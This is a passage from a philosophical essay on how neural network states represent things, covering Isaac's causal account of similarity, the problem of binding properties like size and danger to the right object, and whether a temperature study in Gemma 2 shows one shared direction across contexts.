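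Isaac, in *Objective Similarity and Mental Representation*, tries to do without such a user. He analyses similarity as a structure-preserving mapping, but counts only mappings that causal processes produce. This restriction is meant to exclude most of the arbitrary mappings that make similarity trivial, such as the one from a network's states to a spoon, a river and the Moon. It is also meant to give the relation a direction, because the viper causes the state but not vice versa. No choice of M_r could provide a direction, because every d_r is symmetric.

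Isaac's restriction suits neural networks better than Giere's account because it refers to how a state arose and not to anyone's intentions. But it leaves part of the schema unfilled, because the causal process that produced a state narrows the list of respects without selecting one. A photograph of a viper, for example, preserves the snake's length, the camera angle and the brightness of the light, and a long snake far away can take up as much of the picture as a short one nearby. Adding a condition about how the state is used would narrow the list further, because later processing may respond to length and not to brightness.

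Explaining error also requires something more, because mapping each state to whatever caused it runs into the disjunction problem. Isaac's condition has to apply only to normal or successful causes, and a full account has to specify which causes those are. Causation also doesn't always run from the thing to its representation. An architect's plan represents a house that does not yet exist, and if all goes well, the plan helps cause the house.

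Isaac has since become more cautious about the language of structure. In *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (2019), he suggests that we should understand appeals to isomorphism as allegorical, because philosophers and scientists have taken a technical term from mathematics and used it in very different fields. On this reading, someone who claims that a network's states are "isomorphic" to sizes would still need to say literally which states, sizes and causal processes they mean.

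### Which size goes with which danger?

A representation of several things has to preserve which properties belong to which thing. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding the vectors of the animals in it. A mouse at (1, 1) and an elephant at (10, 7) give (11, 8). A small, dangerous animal at (1, 7) and a large, harmless one at (10, 1) also give (11, 8). M_size and M_danger give the correct totals in both cases, but they cannot show whether the dangerous animal is the large one.

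A language model has a separate vector for each token, so it can represent "mouse" and "elephant" separately. Keeping animals distinct is harder when a text describes one of them in several places. After "The viper slid under the elephant. It was small but deadly", the network has to connect both "small" and "deadly" to the viper. Besides directions for size and danger, it needs some link between each value and its animal, such as a marker that the relevant states share.

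Methods for finding images can combine respects without binding them in this way. Wang and colleagues let a user search for paintings with the subject of one picture and the brushwork of another, by adding the two similarity scores. *CLAY* (2026) also handles several conditions at once, such as a dog's species and its location. Adding scores gives useful results, but it lets a high score in one respect make up for a low score in another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same total as 0.6 and 0.6. The sum also does not require both matches to involve the same object. An account of representation must require this, because "the small one is deadly" can be true when "the large one is deadly" is false.

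### The same respect in another context

We would like to be able to say that two states in different contexts both represent size. This is straightforward if the same direction represents size in both contexts, but *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does.

They studied temperature in a small version of Google's language model Gemma 2. They made vectors for 18 expressions about water, such as "ice" and "boiling water", and for each degree from −20 to 110 °C. Each vector was the average state from texts that expressed the concept minus the average state from texts that did not. They then calculated "moves", which are differences between two water vectors or between two Celsius vectors. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured the cosine distance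 between every pair of water moves, did the same for the Celsius moves, and compared the two sets of distances by rank correlation.

The experiment therefore measured whether differences within one group have the same pattern as differences within the other, not how far apart ice and steam are in temperature or how near "boiling water" is to "100 °C". The correlation was 0.62. It still averaged 0.31 when Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, because two differences that share an endpoint tend to be similar under any labelling. Only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.41, so the match is real but less impressive than 0.62 sounds.

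The directions hardly matched. The average cosine between a move between water expressions and its Celsius counterpart was 0.07. A researcher who found a direction for temperature among the numbers and put it into M_r would probably miss most of the difference between icy and boiling water. However, there could still be a faint shared direction that later weights could read. If two moves each have a cosine of 0.26 with some direction and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the moves is 0.26², or about 0.07.

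If the two groups share only a pattern, something has to establish that the pattern concerns temperature in both. In this experiment, the researchers decided beforehand which water expression went with which temperature. They found similar matches for three metaphors, such as argument as war, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise". But among five professions with matching roles, such as doctor and lawyer, only two of the ten pairs did significantly better than shuffling. The main findings also held in two larger models. Cowley and colleagues leave open whether any of the models uses these patterns, so the experiment does not show that the patterns arose from a need to compare the two groups.

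Comparisons between networks need an independent criterion too. The vectors that Iordan and colleagues trained on nature and on transport lie in separate spaces, and a direction in one has no automatic counterpart in the other. One way to match directions is by how the networks use them. If two networks each choose cages for animals, we can find the weights that each relies on and compare what happens when we change the states along them. The networks could then represent size in the same sense even if one was also more sensitive to danger and so had different distances between animals.

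### Alike in every tracked respect

Suppose a network tracks only size and danger, and two vipers match in both. Each viper produces the state (2, 9), so every d_r between the two states is zero and later processing cannot treat the vipers differently.

A researcher may reach this conclusion too soon, having found only some of the respects that the network tracks. Grand and colleagues tested 17 features in a space of 300 dimensions, so two words could match on all 17 scales and still differ in at least 283 dimensions. *Anxiety about the internal*, a blog post about isomorphism and perception, describes a representation as having a value for each feature that it causally registers, and treats the question of which features those are as important. A list of the scales that a researcher has tried does not answer that question, because it is about the system.

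Two vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in a respect that matters, so high overall similarity can't replace a complete list of respects. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image generators that turn a requested class, such as a breed of dog, into a vector. The cosine between vectors for different classes reached about 0.99. If a generator still draws the requested class, small differences between these vectors must determine which class it draws. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a weight of 0 on the first entry and 1 on the second gives outputs of 1 and −1.

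Even if the two vipers produce identical states, one state may be about the viper on the left and the other about the viper on the right. Someone who cannot tell twins apart can still look at one and mistakenly call her by her sister's name. The mistake depends on which twin the person is looking at, not on her appearance. Similarly, a state can be about the left-hand viper because light from that viper reached the camera. The respects supply the values in the schema, but x needs a separate condition.

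A defender of respects could drop x and say that the state represents any viper with that size and danger. This may be enough for a network that assigns vipers to identical cages, because either viper can go in either cage, but it is not enough for a network that follows one viper through a video. If two snakes cross under a leaf and the network follows the wrong one out, it has mistaken one snake for the other, even though every size and danger value it recorded is correct.
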